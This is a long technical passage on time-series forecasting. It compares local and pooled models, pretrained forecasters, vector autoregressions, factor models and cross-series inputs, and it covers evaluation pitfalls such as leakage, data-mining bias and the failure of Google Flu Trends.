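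They also report that local models do about as well when the processes are simple and the series moderately long, and that the method works less well when the groups are not clearly distinct, as is common in real collections. Because the validation data are used to assign each series to a group, errors on those data understate the true forecast error, and a fair test needs later data.

### Electricity demand

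Electricity demand is a harder test of pooling because each series contains years of hourly readings. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, 2025) compares local and global models that forecast demand one hour ahead in 42 areas of Alberta. It uses the same types of model for both, so the comparison isolates the effect of pooling better than the M5 study does. The models are ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and two versions of boosted trees. The table gives the average absolute error as a percentage of each area's peak demand.

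| Model | Local | One global model | Areas grouped by local model | Observations grouped by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.19 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.23 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.22 |

Pooling improved the trees by about 3% and made ridge regression about 2% worse. A tree predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot forecast demand outside the range of those outcomes, and data from other areas widen that range. A linear model can extrapolate from its own area's data, so it gains less from the others. Grouping areas whose local models had similar coefficients or relied on similar predictors (third column) nearly restored ridge regression to its local accuracy. The trees did best when the researchers grouped individual observations, giving more weight to the most informative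 predictors.

Local ridge regression, a simple model, was the most accurate, but a comparison limited to tree models would have favored pooling. The differences were small, and for yearly peaks in demand, pooled models had lower average errors than local ones. Each area has only one such peak a year, so even a long hourly record contains few examples.

Triebe and colleagues tested grouping on more than 100 points in an American grid. They sorted the points into three groups by statistical features such as trend and seasonal strength, then fitted one global model to each group. Grouping did not help at individual points, where the MASE went from 0.86 to 0.87, but it lowered the MASE for total demand from 0.72 to 0.68. They suggest that models fitted to different groups make less similar errors, which partly cancel when the forecasts are added. The best result at individual points was 14% better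 than repeating the value from 48 hours earlier, which is a weak baseline. They did not fit separate local models to the individual points, so the study gives no evidence on whether pooling beats local models.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained forecasting models pool more widely than the models in any of these studies. Their developers train one large model on many collections of series, from web traffic to weather, and users then apply it to a new series without refitting. The training data need not include a series exactly like a retailer's umbrella sales, as long as the model has learned to recognise trends, seasons, sudden jumps and other common patterns in the recent history it receives.

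Two public benchmarks compare pretrained models with older methods. GIFT-Eval, from Salesforce, contains about 144,000 series from seven fields. Fev-bench, from researchers mostly at Amazon, has 100 forecasting tasks, 46 of which include additional predictors. By late 2025, pretrained models held the top places on both, ahead of automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. If these results are sound, they are the strongest evidence that pooling can work across unrelated fields.

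Critics doubt the test results of models trained on masses of unrelated series, because the training data may overlap the test data. Triebe and colleagues raise this problem, known as leakage, and also object that such models may not represent the data at hand reliably. The most obvious leakage occurs when a test series also appears in the training data, perhaps under another name or as monthly totals of the same daily figures. The model can then partly reproduce values from its training data instead of forecasting them. This can easily happen by accident because public datasets circulate widely.

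Leakage can also occur when no test series appears in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on electricity demand in 30 countries up to 2023 and tests it on a 31st country in 2020. The training data includes the collapse in demand elsewhere during the same lockdowns, which nobody forecasting in early 2020 could have known about. If shared shocks account for 30% of the variance of forecast errors, a model that had learned those shocks perfectly could cut its mean squared error by 30% and its root mean squared error by 16%, as much as the gap between the global model and exponential smoothing in the M5 study. This is an upper limit, because the model would have to recognise when the shock occurs, either from the dates it receives or from the pattern just before the shock.

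Ordinary global models can have the same problem. The M4 series end at different dates, so one series' training data can cover the period in which another is tested. This cannot happen in M5, where all the series are tested on the same dates, after the training data ends.

GIFT-Eval provides a separate training collection that excludes its test data, and its leaderboard marks models whose training data overlap the tests. These measures address leakage from repeated series but not necessarily from shared dates. Some developers train only on artificial data. TabPFN-TS, for example, uses a model trained this way, and it too beat the standard statistical methods on GIFT-Eval. Memory of real events cannot explain that result, so leakage is unlikely to account for the whole advantage of pretrained models. It could still affect the size of the advantage and the ranking of the leading models. Testing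 on dates after a model's training data ends would rule out both kinds of leakage.

### Conditions that recur

Local models with more coefficients need longer series to catch up with global models. In the mixed linear autoregressions of Hewamalage and colleagues, a local model using ten past values was the worst model on the shortest series, but it beat every global model when the series had 180 values. A local model using two past values needed much less data. A long series can also contain little information. The M5 series have 1,941 days of training data, yet pooling still appeared to help, probably because many products sell nothing on most days.

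Adding series helps a global model but doesn't affect a local one. In the simulations with 18 values per series, the simplest local model was the most accurate when there were few series, but pooled regression overtook it as the number of series grew.

Similarity between series matters most for simple global models. Pooled regression was less accurate than local models on most of the mixed simulations and did badly on the full M4 collection. Neural networks and tree models did better, especially when they had information about the type of series. For these more flexible models, dividing the collection into similar groups has usually changed the error by only a few per cent, and very small groups can increase it.

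Flexible global models are better suited to complex patterns, since a single short series rarely contains enough data to fit a flexible model. Their computing time varies greatly. In one simulated collection of 100 series, the recurrent network took three hours to fit and run, and boosted trees took ten seconds. The local autoregressions took nearly two minutes, and pooled regression took less than one second. On linear data, the slower models usually did not improve the forecasts.

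Global models also seem to need less frequent refitting. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten global models on daily M4 series, M5 and a newer set of weekly online sales. Even without refitting during a test period of about a year, their point forecasts lost less than 5% in accuracy, and some improved. Local exponential smoothing models became less accurate the longer they went without refitting. Estimates of uncertainty worsened more than point forecasts, so a retailer that uses them to set safety stocks has more reason to refit regularly.

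## Whether another series' past improves a forecast

Most of the global models that did well in competitions and benchmarks predict each series from its own past. A forecaster who has the other series can also use them as inputs, which can improve a forecast in two ways.

The other series may move first. Water that passes an upstream gauge today reaches the town downstream tomorrow, so the upstream reading contains information that the town's readings don't yet show. Printer sales predict later ink sales in the same way.

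Another series may also improve a forecast by helping to measure something that both series depend on. In the storm example, last week's battery sales could not improve the umbrella forecast, because umbrella sales already showed exactly how much demand would carry over. Real sales figures are noisier. Suppose that underlying demand has a variance of 1, that 90% of it carries over from week to week, and that each product's sales equal this demand plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Forecasting umbrella sales from last week's umbrella sales alone gives a mean squared error of 1.60. Adding last week's battery sales lowers it to 1.46, and adding last week's sales of nine other products, including batteries, lowers it to 1.26, because much of the noise cancels out.

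### Vector autoregressions

The standard way to use several histories at once is a vector autoregression, which Christopher Sims brought into macroeconomics around 1980. For $p$ series and $L$ past values of each, Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, write it as

$$y_t = v + \sum_{i=1}^{L} A_i\, y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ lists the values of all the series at time $t$, $v$ lists the constants, and each $A_i$ is a $p \times p$ table of coefficients. If the series are inflation, output growth and an interest rate, one entry of $A_1$ is the effect of last month's interest rate on this month's inflation. To forecast several months ahead, the forecaster feeds the model's forecasts back into it, so an error in forecasting one series spreads to later forecasts of the others.

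With $p$ series and $L$ past values of each, the model has $p^2L$ coefficients besides the constants. Twenty series with four past values each require $20 \times 20 \times 4 = 1{,}600$ coefficients, compared with 80 for twenty separate autoregressions.

With 50 years of quarterly data, the earlier rule of thumb implies that estimating the 80 coefficients in each equation adds about 40% of the shock variance to the mean squared error, while estimating only the four on a series' own past values adds 2%. The other 19 series would have to explain about 27% of the variance that the target's own past leaves unexplained before including them improved the forecast. The true threshold is higher, because the rule understates estimation error when there are this many coefficients for the number of observations. A single well-chosen series adds only four coefficients, which raise the error by about 2%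 of the shock variance. Even a series that truly Granger-causes the target can make forecasts worse if using it reduces the error by less than estimating its coefficients adds.

### Shrinking towards random walks

One remedy keeps all the coefficients but pulls their estimates towards a simple forecast. Robert Litterman and others in Minnesota developed the best-known version, the Minnesota prior, around 1980. It starts by assuming that every series is a random walk, with a coefficient of 1 on its own last value and 0 on everything else. The data can move the estimates from these values, but weak evidence moves them only a little.

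In a common version, the coefficient on series $j$ from $l$ periods ago, in the equation for series $i$, has a prior standard deviation of

$$\frac{\lambda}{l}\ \text{ if } i=j, \qquad \frac{\lambda\theta}{l}\cdot\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_j}\ \text{ if } i\neq j$$

A smaller $\lambda$ holds every coefficient closer to its starting value. Setting $\theta$ below 1 restrains the coefficients on other series more than those on the target's own past, and dividing by $l$ restrains the coefficients on older values more than those on recent ones. The ratio of typical shock sizes, $\sigma_i/\sigma_j$, adjusts for differences in units.

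Each estimate is then roughly a weighted average of the estimate from the data alone and the random-walk value, which takes the place of the group average in partial pooling. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, $\theta$ is 0.5 and the two series have shocks of the same size. Suppose also that the data alone give a coefficient of 0.10 on the other series, with a standard error of 0.10. If the coefficient is on the other series' latest value, the prior standard deviation is also 0.10, and the estimate falls to 0.05. If it is on the value from four periods ago, the prior standard deviation is 0.025, and the estimate falls to about 0.006.

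A random walk is a sensible starting point for levels, because it is hard to improve on the last value as a forecast. For changes and other stationary series, forecasters usually start the own-past coefficient at zero or some other value below 1. Chen and Wang stress that the results depend on the starting values and on how tightly the prior holds the estimates to them. An alternative, LASSO, penalises coefficients so that many become exactly zero. It suits a system in which a few series matter a lot and the rest hardly at all.

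### A few factors in place of many series

Another remedy compresses the predictors before the forecasting begins. A factor model assumes that a few common movements, such as the business cycle, account for most of what the series share. With one factor $f_t$, series $i$ is

$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the series responds to the factor and $e_{i,t}$ is its own separate movement. The forecaster estimates the factor and uses it alongside the target's own past:

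$$y_{t+h} = c + \beta f_t + \phi\, y_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

Three factors need three coefficients in this equation, whether they summarise 20 series or 200.

Forecasters usually estimate the factors with principal components. The first component is whichever weighted average of the series varies the most, and the second is whichever varies the most among those uncorrelated with the first. Suppose a factor accounts for 20% of the variance of each of 100 series and the rest is independent across series. Any one series has a correlation of 0.45 with the factor, but the average of all 100 has a correlation of 0.98. James Stock and Mark Watson proved in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* that forecasts from the estimated factors converge to forecasts from the true ones as the numbers of series and dates both grow.

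Castle, Clements and Hendry (2012), in *Forecasting by factors, by variables, or both?*, show that if the separate movements are unrelated across series, the best linear forecast of each series needs only the factors and that series' own past. They also cite evidence that the American economy may not fit this description very well.

Forecasters make the series stationary before extracting factors because principal components capture whatever varies most, which in levels is usually the trends. Even unrelated trends can look like a common factor. A random walk's deviations from its average can be written as a sum of waves, and the slowest wave, which completes half a cycle over the sample, accounts for $6/\pi^2$ of the variance on average. The first principal component of a large collection of independent random walks therefore accounts for about 61% of the total variance, and the first three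 together account for about 83%. The first component accounts for only about 2% of the variance in the changes of 100 such walks over 400 dates.

A forecaster typically takes changes in the logarithms of output and prices and plain changes in interest rates, then rescales each series to the same variance so that units don't matter. Differencing discards cointegrating relationships, but the forecaster can add an error-correction term for those that seem reliable.

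The main evidence for factor models is now old. Stock and Watson (1998) used 224 monthly series to forecast American inflation and industrial production, and beat several leading benchmark models. The published version, *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), used 215 predictors to forecast eight monthly series 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. In simulated real-time forecasts from 1970 to 1998, the factor models were more accurate than univariate autoregressions, which use only the target series' own past. This is direct evidence that the pasts of other series can help.

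Later results suggest that the gains are mostly limited to short horizons. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* found that factors improved short-horizon forecasts of output and investment growth, but did not increase how far ahead forecasts had any value. Castle and colleagues forecast American GDP one, four and eight quarters ahead with data up to 2011, and the relative performance of factor models declined with the horizon. A stationary factor returns to its average, so its current value gradually stops being informative. If 90% of a factor's deviation from its average carries over each month, today's value explains 81% of its variance next month, 28% in six months and less than 1% in two years.

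Castle and colleagues also found that factors offer little protection against sudden shifts in a series' average, like those in the 2008 financial crisis. Adding predictors helps with such a shift only if one of them signals it in advance.

### Why ignoring the other series often works better

Machine-learning researchers call each series in a collection a channel. A channel-independent model is a global model that forecasts each series from its own past, while a channel-dependent model takes all the series as inputs. The channel-dependent model has more information, so one would expect it to forecast more accurately.

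Han, Ye and Zhan found the opposite in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (2023), which predates the current pretrained models. They trained seven kinds of model, from linear regression to Transformers (neural networks that learn how much weight to give each part of their input), on nine public datasets that included electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and influenza. For almost every kind of model, the channel-independent version had an average error at least 20% lower. Its mean absolute error was more than 10% lower in 92 cases and more than 10% higher in three.

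They attribute this to a trade-off between capacity and robustness. A channel-dependent model can represent more relationships, but it also learns more patterns that may not last. In their datasets, the autocorrelations of individual series often differed considerably between the training and test periods. A linear channel-independent model depends only on the autocorrelations averaged across all the series, which changed less.

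Suppose two products have carry-overs of 0.8 and 0.4 in the training data, and 0.5 and 0.7 in the test data. Separate models would be wrong by 0.3 for each product. A shared model would learn 0.6 and be wrong by 0.1 for each, and this smaller error would add a ninth as much to the mean squared error. Sharing helps here because the two changes cancel. If both carry-overs had fallen by 0.3, it would not have helped.

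The example has no cross-series inputs, which points to a weakness in the evidence, because Han and colleagues changed two things at once. Their linear channel-independent model shared its parameters across series, while the channel-dependent one had extra inputs and separate parameters for every target. Part of the difference between the models is therefore the ordinary gain from pooling. The number of coefficients matters too. With 96 past hours from each of 321 electricity customers, a linear channel-dependent model needs 30,816 coefficients for every value it forecasts, more than the 26,304 hours in the dataset.

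Han and colleagues modified the channel-dependent method to predict residuals and penalise complexity, and it then beat the channel-independent method in most cases. This suggests that the other series did contain useful information. Like the Minnesota prior, the modified method allows the other series to affect the forecast but requires stronger evidence that they matter.

More recent designs combine the two approaches. *HPMixer* (2026) does so on the grounds that a model using only one of them does well on some datasets and badly on others. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) keeps the inputs separate but fits one model to all the series and then adjusts it for each, so the series no longer have to share the same parameters.

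A channel-independent model can outperform models that mix series, even when economic theory links the series closely. Chen and Wang searched 192 combinations of Transformer design and training length for forecasting American inflation, industrial production and interest rates. Some combinations mixed the three series, but the one that performed best on data before 2020 was channel-independent. From 2020 to 2024, it forecast inflation and production better than an earlier Transformer that mixed the series, but interest rates much worse. Averaged over all variables and horizons, its error was 0.99 times that of the last-value forecast, compared with 0.93 for the earlier Transformer and 0.80 for LASSO, a regularized linear regression. The two Transformers differed in several other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of mixing.

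### Related, useful and used

Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, show that three natural ways of choosing which inputs to add to a forecast give different answers. An input is related to the target if its past correlates with the target's future. It is useful if it reduces the error of a specific model that already has the target's own past. A trained model uses it if replacing the input's history with its history from another date makes the forecasts worse.

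In tests on nine collections of traffic, electricity, weather, solar and transformer data, which series were most related depended on how far ahead the forecast was. In one traffic dataset, the ten sensors most correlated with a given sensor five minutes ahead had almost no overlap with the ten most correlated four hours ahead. The correlations were between unfiltered readings with strong daily cycles, so some of this difference probably reflects when each road is busy rather than a direct link between the roads.

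Next they tested whether choosing inputs separately for each forecasting distance gives better forecasts than using one set for all distances. They chose the inputs with ridge regression, after removing the part of each candidate that the target's own past could predict. The table shows how often the distance-specific choice gave better forecasts, and by how much. Each case is one dataset at one forecasting distance.

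| Forecasting model | Cases improved | Mean gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 21 of 32 | 5.16% | 1.04% |
| Small neural network with the same inputs | 13 of 20 | 2.14% | 1.85% |
| iTransformer | 11 of 20 | 0.21% | 0.08% |

For ridge regression, a few large gains account for most of the mean gain, including 17% on one set of transformer data at the longest forecast horizon. Coin tosses would give 21 or more wins out of 32 about 6% of the time, so the number of wins alone is weak evidence.

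The gains almost vanished in iTransformer, a strong neural forecaster that weighs the series against one another. When the researchers restricted the network's last block to the chosen inputs, the 17% gain became a loss of 0.01%. Across the 20 cases, the gains in ridge regression had almost no relation to those in iTransformer. One possible reason is that the earlier blocks had already mixed the series, so information from an excluded series could still reach the forecast. Four gentler ways of steering the network towards the chosen inputs didn't help consistently either.

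iTransformer was not ignoring the other series. When the researchers replaced the histories of all the other series at once, its error rose in all eight cases they tested, by 16% on average. But its reliance was often spread very thinly. For electricity demand 192 hours ahead, replacing all the other customers raised the error by 53%, while replacing any one of those tested raised it by only 0.03% on average. Many customers follow similar daily patterns, so one can stand in for another.

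The inputs that the network relied on most were not the ones that ridge regression had found useful. Two other neural networks, TimesNet and TimeMixer, each relied on different inputs, and the rank correlations between the three networks were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Repeated measurements on the same network mostly agreed well, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. One model is therefore not enough to tell which series matter in general. Reliance on an input also doesn't prove that the input improves the forecast, because a model trained to use it will do badly when it is scrambled, even if a model trained without it would have been just as accurate.

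To measure the benefit more directly, Choi, Park and Cho took a finished channel-independent forecaster and trained a small, limited correction based on the other series. The most cautious version improved the forecasts in 12 of 16 cases, but reduced the mean squared error by only 0.39% overall. A less cautious version reduced it by 1.01%. On these four datasets, using the other series gave a real but very small improvement over a good forecast from each series' own past.

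### Pretrained models that accept other series

Several pretrained forecasting models now accept other series as inputs without refitting. This would avoid the need to estimate hundreds of coefficients, if the model can detect a relationship from the history it receives. Average accuracy on a benchmark cannot show whether it does. If the other series don't improve a forecast, they may contain nothing useful, or the model may have failed to use the information in them.

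In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with artificial data in which they knew exactly what each series could contribute. They tested five pretrained models: Chronos-2 (Amazon), TimesFM-3 (Google), TiRex-2 (NX-AI), CITRAS-FM (Hitachi) and t0-beta (The Forecasting Company). They compared these with simple models fitted only to the same history that the pretrained models received.

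One experiment tested whether forecasts include a target's delayed response to signals in another series. Each history was nearly 800 steps long. A signal such as a short spike appeared nine times in one series, and after a fixed delay the target rose, fell or did both. Similar signals with the opposite sign had no effect. The researchers then added a tenth signal and measured how much of the expected response appeared in the forecast, with 1 for a full response and 0 for none.

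When the signal and the response came at the same time, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 predicted part of the response, and the other three models predicted very little of it. A delay of only eight steps lowered TimesFM-3's score by 0.49. Chronos-2 did better with short delays, but both models responded weakly once the signal was already in the past. That is the only case that matters to a forecaster who has just the other series' history. A simple regression averaged between 0.67 and 0.78 at every delay. Its design gave it some advantage by assuming rare, large signals followed by temporary responses, but it had to estimate the delay and the shape of the response from the data.

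In an even simpler test, the target was an exact copy of the other series from 8 or 16 steps earlier, so the other series' history already contained every value to be forecast. Chronos-2 benefited strongly from having the other series as input. The other four models did about as badly as they did without it, with average errors of around 0.80. A sparse linear regression had an error of 0.001.

A third experiment resembled the noisy sales example. The target depended on a hidden, slowly changing quantity, and the other series were noisy measurements of that quantity. The table shows the average absolute error over the next eight steps. The best possible forecast uses the true parameters, while the fitted state-space model, a standard statistical model, estimates them from the same history.

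| Model | Target only | One noisy series | 16 different noisy series | 16 copies of one noisy series | One noisy and 15 irrelevant series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.790 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.779 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.792 |
| t0-beta | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
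| Fitted state-space model | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.764 |
| Best possible forecast | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The best possible forecast improved by only 5% with 16 informative series, because most of the target's variation was unpredictable. The fitted model achieved almost all of that gain. TimesFM-3 came closest among the pretrained models, with a gain of about 4%. Chronos-2 forecast more accurately with four informative series than with 16.

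Adding irrelevant series raised the errors of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and t0-beta. For TiRex-2, 15 irrelevant series removed nearly all the benefit of the one useful series. Adding exact copies, which contain no new information, also raised Chronos-2's error but slightly lowered CITRAS-FM's. Neither irrelevant series nor copies had much effect on TimesFM-3, so pretrained models don't necessarily have this weakness.

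The state-space model had an unfair advantage, because its equations could represent exactly the process that generated the data. The sparse linear regression that had solved the copying test lacked this advantage, and with 15 irrelevant series its error was 0.822, worse than every pretrained model's. Choi, Jang and colleagues therefore show that the data contained the information and that a suitable simple model could extract it, but they do not show that simple models are better in general.

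### Gains on real tasks

Additional inputs do improve pretrained models' forecasts on real data. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ran t0-alpha, an earlier version of the same company's model, on the 42 fev-bench tasks that have additional inputs, once with those inputs and once without. Skill is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the error from repeating the value from one season earlier.

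| Additional inputs | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Gain (95% interval) | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future values known | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.9) | 19 |
| Past values only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 2.7 (1.0 to 4.2) | 9 |

These gains are reductions of about 10% and 4% in the model's own error. Because both runs used the same model, this comparison isolates the effect of the inputs much better than comparing different models would.

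The larger gain comes mostly from values that the forecaster knows in advance, such as holidays, planned promotions and the grid operator's next-day forecasts, so most of it is not evidence about other series' pasts. The biggest improvement, 51%, came from adding forecasts of electricity demand and of wind and solar output to a forecast of German electricity prices. Adding promotions, holidays and opening days reduced the error for a drugstore chain by 43%. However, the inputs made the forecasts worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, by up to 15%, on an electricity series with weather data.

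The 2.7 points for past values bear directly on whether another series' history helps, but the evidence for them is weaker. The 12 tasks include four versions of British COVID-19 data and three of one wind-power dataset, so they provide fewer independent tests than were assumed in calculating the interval. The model had also seen some of the datasets in training, although this was true of both runs.

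The artificial tests and the benchmark gains are compatible. Daily sales and electricity demand data repeat the same relationship hundreds of times, often with little or no delay, while the signal experiment offered nine examples. A model can use the relationships in the sales and demand data and still miss the one in the signal experiment.

### When an input helps

A series that moves at the same time as the target helps most when its future values are known. When they aren't, the forecaster needs a series that moves before the target. Forecasters sometimes forecast the input first instead, and then treat that forecast as known. Choi, Jang and colleagues tried this, using temperature to forecast electricity demand, wind speed to forecast wind power, and customer numbers to forecast shop sales. All five models did worse on all three tasks, by a standard score for forecasts with uncertainty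 ranges. For wind power, TimesFM-3's ranges were meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, but they did so only 26% of the time, down from 72%. The second step adds no information and ignores the uncertainty in the first forecast. Running it on 100 possible paths of wind speed instead of one raised that figure to 73%.

The input must also improve on forecasts from the target's own past by more than the error introduced by estimating its coefficients. In a regression, adding four past values of the input raises the expected squared forecast error by about 2% of the shock variance with 200 observations and 8% with 50. An input that explains 5% of what the target's own past leaves unexplained is therefore worth adding with 200 observations but not with 50. A pretrained model avoids this estimation error, but irrelevant inputs can still make its forecasts worse.

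Finally, the relationship between the series has to last. In another of Choi, Jang and colleagues' experiments, Chronos-2 had an average error of 0.80 without the extra input and 0.59 with future values of a reliable one. When those future values became unrelated to the target without warning, the error rose to 1.26, so the input added about twice as much error as it had previously removed. A fitted vector autoregression had an error of 1.21. No model can detect such a break from a history in which the relationship always held.

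Inputs can also move outside their historical range. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models on 88,476 series in which the future inputs sometimes took values, or included medical treatments, absent from the same series' history. Errors were higher with the new values in 52 of 54 comparisons. One of the datasets is used to forecast the flow of German rivers from upstream gauges, a very clear case of one series leading another. Even there, every model's errors grew as the upstream flow moved further outside its historical range, although extreme flows are probably harder to forecast with any method.

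## Checking a relationship or a pooled model on new data

Analysts who distrust correlations between levels, economists who keep cointegrating relationships and forecasters who pool hundreds of series would all accept better forecasts of data not used to build the model as evidence. A spurious relationship can fit the past very well, but there is no reason to expect it to continue. Tests on new data still go wrong, usually because later data leaks into the model, because the forecaster tries so many models that one succeeds by luck, or because the baseline is too weak.

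### Rolling-origin evaluation

The standard procedure is to make a forecast at each date in the history, using only the data available on that date. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecaster may use. Suppose a shop has 120 months of data and wants to know whether battery sales help forecast umbrella sales.

1. Choose a first origin, such as month 60, that leaves enough data before it to fit a model and enough after it to test one.
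2. Using only data up to the origin, decide whether to difference, estimate any trend, seasonal pattern or scale, and choose the lags and inputs.
3. Fit the umbrella model with battery sales and again without them, keeping everything else the same.
4. Forecast the next month with both models and with the last value, and record the three errors.
5. Move the origin forward by a month and repeat from step 2.
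6. Compare the three sets of errors over the same months.

The model without battery sales isolates their effect, and the last-value forecast shows whether either model is worth using.

Most leaks occur in step 2. A trend line fitted to all 120 months of sales depends on the later months, so a "forecast" of month 61 that uses it draws on data that would not yet have been available. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, point out that several studies of Google searches smoothed the whole series before testing their forecasts. When they forecast American flu hospitalisations, they estimated trends from the training data and smoothed with past values only. Raw search volumes made the forecasts worse than using no searches, while cleaned volumes improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at state level. The cleaning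 also combined rare search terms, so detrending accounts for only part of the gain.

Ye, Ashley and Guerard (2015), in *Comparing the effectiveness of traditional vs. mechanized identification methods in post-sample forecasting*, show that equations that fit past data well can forecast new data poorly. They chose equations for American economic series using data up to 1992, then forecast every month from January 1993 to May 2013, re-estimating the coefficients each time. Adding past consumption growth reduced the mean squared error of income forecasts by 6%. The evidence that past inflation helps predict consumption looked even stronger, with one coefficient significant at the 1% level, but including inflation raised the mean squared error of consumption forecasts by 12%. They also used an automated search to choose equations. For all four series they forecast, the equations it chose fitted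 the early data better but predicted the later data worse.

### What a search finds by chance

One hundred series make $100\times99/2 = 4{,}950$ pairs. If either series may lead the other by up to ten months, each pair has 21 lags to check, which makes 103,950 correlations. The table assumes that every series is independent white noise, so the usual significance test is valid.

| Search | Correlations | Expected to pass at 5% | Expected to pass at 1% |
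|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 21 lags | 21 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One target and 99 candidates, 21 lags | 2,079 | 104 | 21 |
| All pairs, same month only | 4,950 | 248 | 50 |
| All pairs, 21 lags | 103,950 | 5,198 | 1,040 |

The largest of the 103,950 correlations would typically be about 0.43 with 100 observations and 0.63 with 40.

An analyst can divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from about two standard errors to about five. With 100 observations, a correlation would then have to exceed about 0.47, and most real relationships would fail. Keeping the 5% level and retesting the significant relationships on new data is usually better. Of the 5,198 false relationships, about 130 would be significant again with the same sign, and about three of those would also be significant with that sign in a second new sample.

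Test data become less reliable as a forecaster uses them to compare more inputs. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 useless inputs on the same test period, and chance alone moves the measured error up or down with a standard deviation of 2%. The best input will appear to reduce the error by nearly 4% on average. A forecaster who chooses an input this way therefore needs a later period to measure how much it reduces the error.

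Differencing doesn't prevent a large search from finding spurious relationships. freerangestats.info's *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017) simulated three unrelated series with 110 observations each, differenced them, and tried to predict one from up to 20 lags of all three. Discarding insignificant terms one at a time left 13, eight of them from the two unrelated series. All eight were "significant", and the equation had an $R^2$ of 0.76. Its forecasts fell sharply because of patterns in the irrelevant series. LASSO, given the same candidates, reduced nearly all the irrelevant coefficients to zero. This was a single simulation, but the problem is general because the final significance tests don't account for the search that selected the terms.

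### Searching among persistent predictors

Searching does more damage when some candidates are strongly autocorrelated. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, studied this in the prediction of stock returns. Monthly returns have little autocorrelation, so one might expect spurious regression not to be a problem. But a return has two parts:

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + Z^*_t + u_{t+1}$$

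Here $\mu + Z^*_t$ is the return that investors could expect at time $t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is unpredictable noise. If the expected return moves slowly, an unrelated predictor that also moves slowly can match it by chance. The noise makes this hard to notice, because the regression's errors show little autocorrelation even when the bias is severe.

Ferson and colleagues simulated an analyst who tries many unrelated predictors and keeps the best. They based the predictors on 500 real economic series, drawn at random from 10,866. The table shows the $t$-value needed for a true 5% test with 66 observations.

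| Predictors tried | No predictable part in returns | Slow-moving expected return, 15% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The two problems reinforce each other because the search tends to select the most persistent predictors, for which the test is least reliable. When the expected return accounted for 10% of the variance, trying 5 to 10 predictors raised the test's threshold as much as trying 50 to 100 would have without persistence.

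They then re-examined 13 predictors from nine well-known studies. Eight had $t$-values above 2, but a search through only ten candidates could have produced all the results. The published predictors had a median autocorrelation of 0.95, compared with 0.02 for the random sample. This fits their explanation, though the contrast is exaggerated because they had differenced 361 of the 500 random series. Later data are more persuasive, since the dividend yield became a popular predictor in the 1980s and stopped working after 1990.

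None of this proves that returns are unpredictable. If expected returns were constant, persistence in the predictor alone would not bias the test. *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* (2003), by the same researchers, recommends subtracting each predictor's average over the previous 12 months from its current value. In an extreme case with 350 months of data and autocorrelations of 0.99, this lowered the required $t$-value from 3.9 to 2.2. The adjustment uses only past data, so it can be used in a rolling evaluation, but it doesn't correct for the number of predictors tried.

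### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google began publishing estimates of US flu activity based on people's searches. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports one to two weeks late.

Google's engineers tested how well each of the 50 million most common searches, on its own, tracked official flu figures in nine regions between 2003 and early 2007. They ranked the searches by average correlation and found that combining the top 45 worked best. The final model's only predictor was the share of all searches that these 45 made up. Searches about high school basketball also ranked in the top 100, because the basketball season coincides with flu season, but they were not included in the model.

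In an out-of-sample test over 42 later weeks, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. But those weeks contained only one flu season, and the data used for fitting contained only four. Although the nine regions supplied 1,152 observations, they all shared the same winters. Almost any search term whose use peaks every January would have done well. The engineers also didn't report how the model compared with a simple forecast from earlier CDC figures.

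The next outbreak, the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, came in spring. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the model captured only 3% of the visits above the normal level during that wave. That September, Google introduced a new version built with data from the start of the pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) evaluated it in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Applied retrospectively to the spring wave, the new version captured 94% of the extra visits, but its training data included that wave. In the winter of 2012–13, it estimated a peak of 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true peak was 6.1%.

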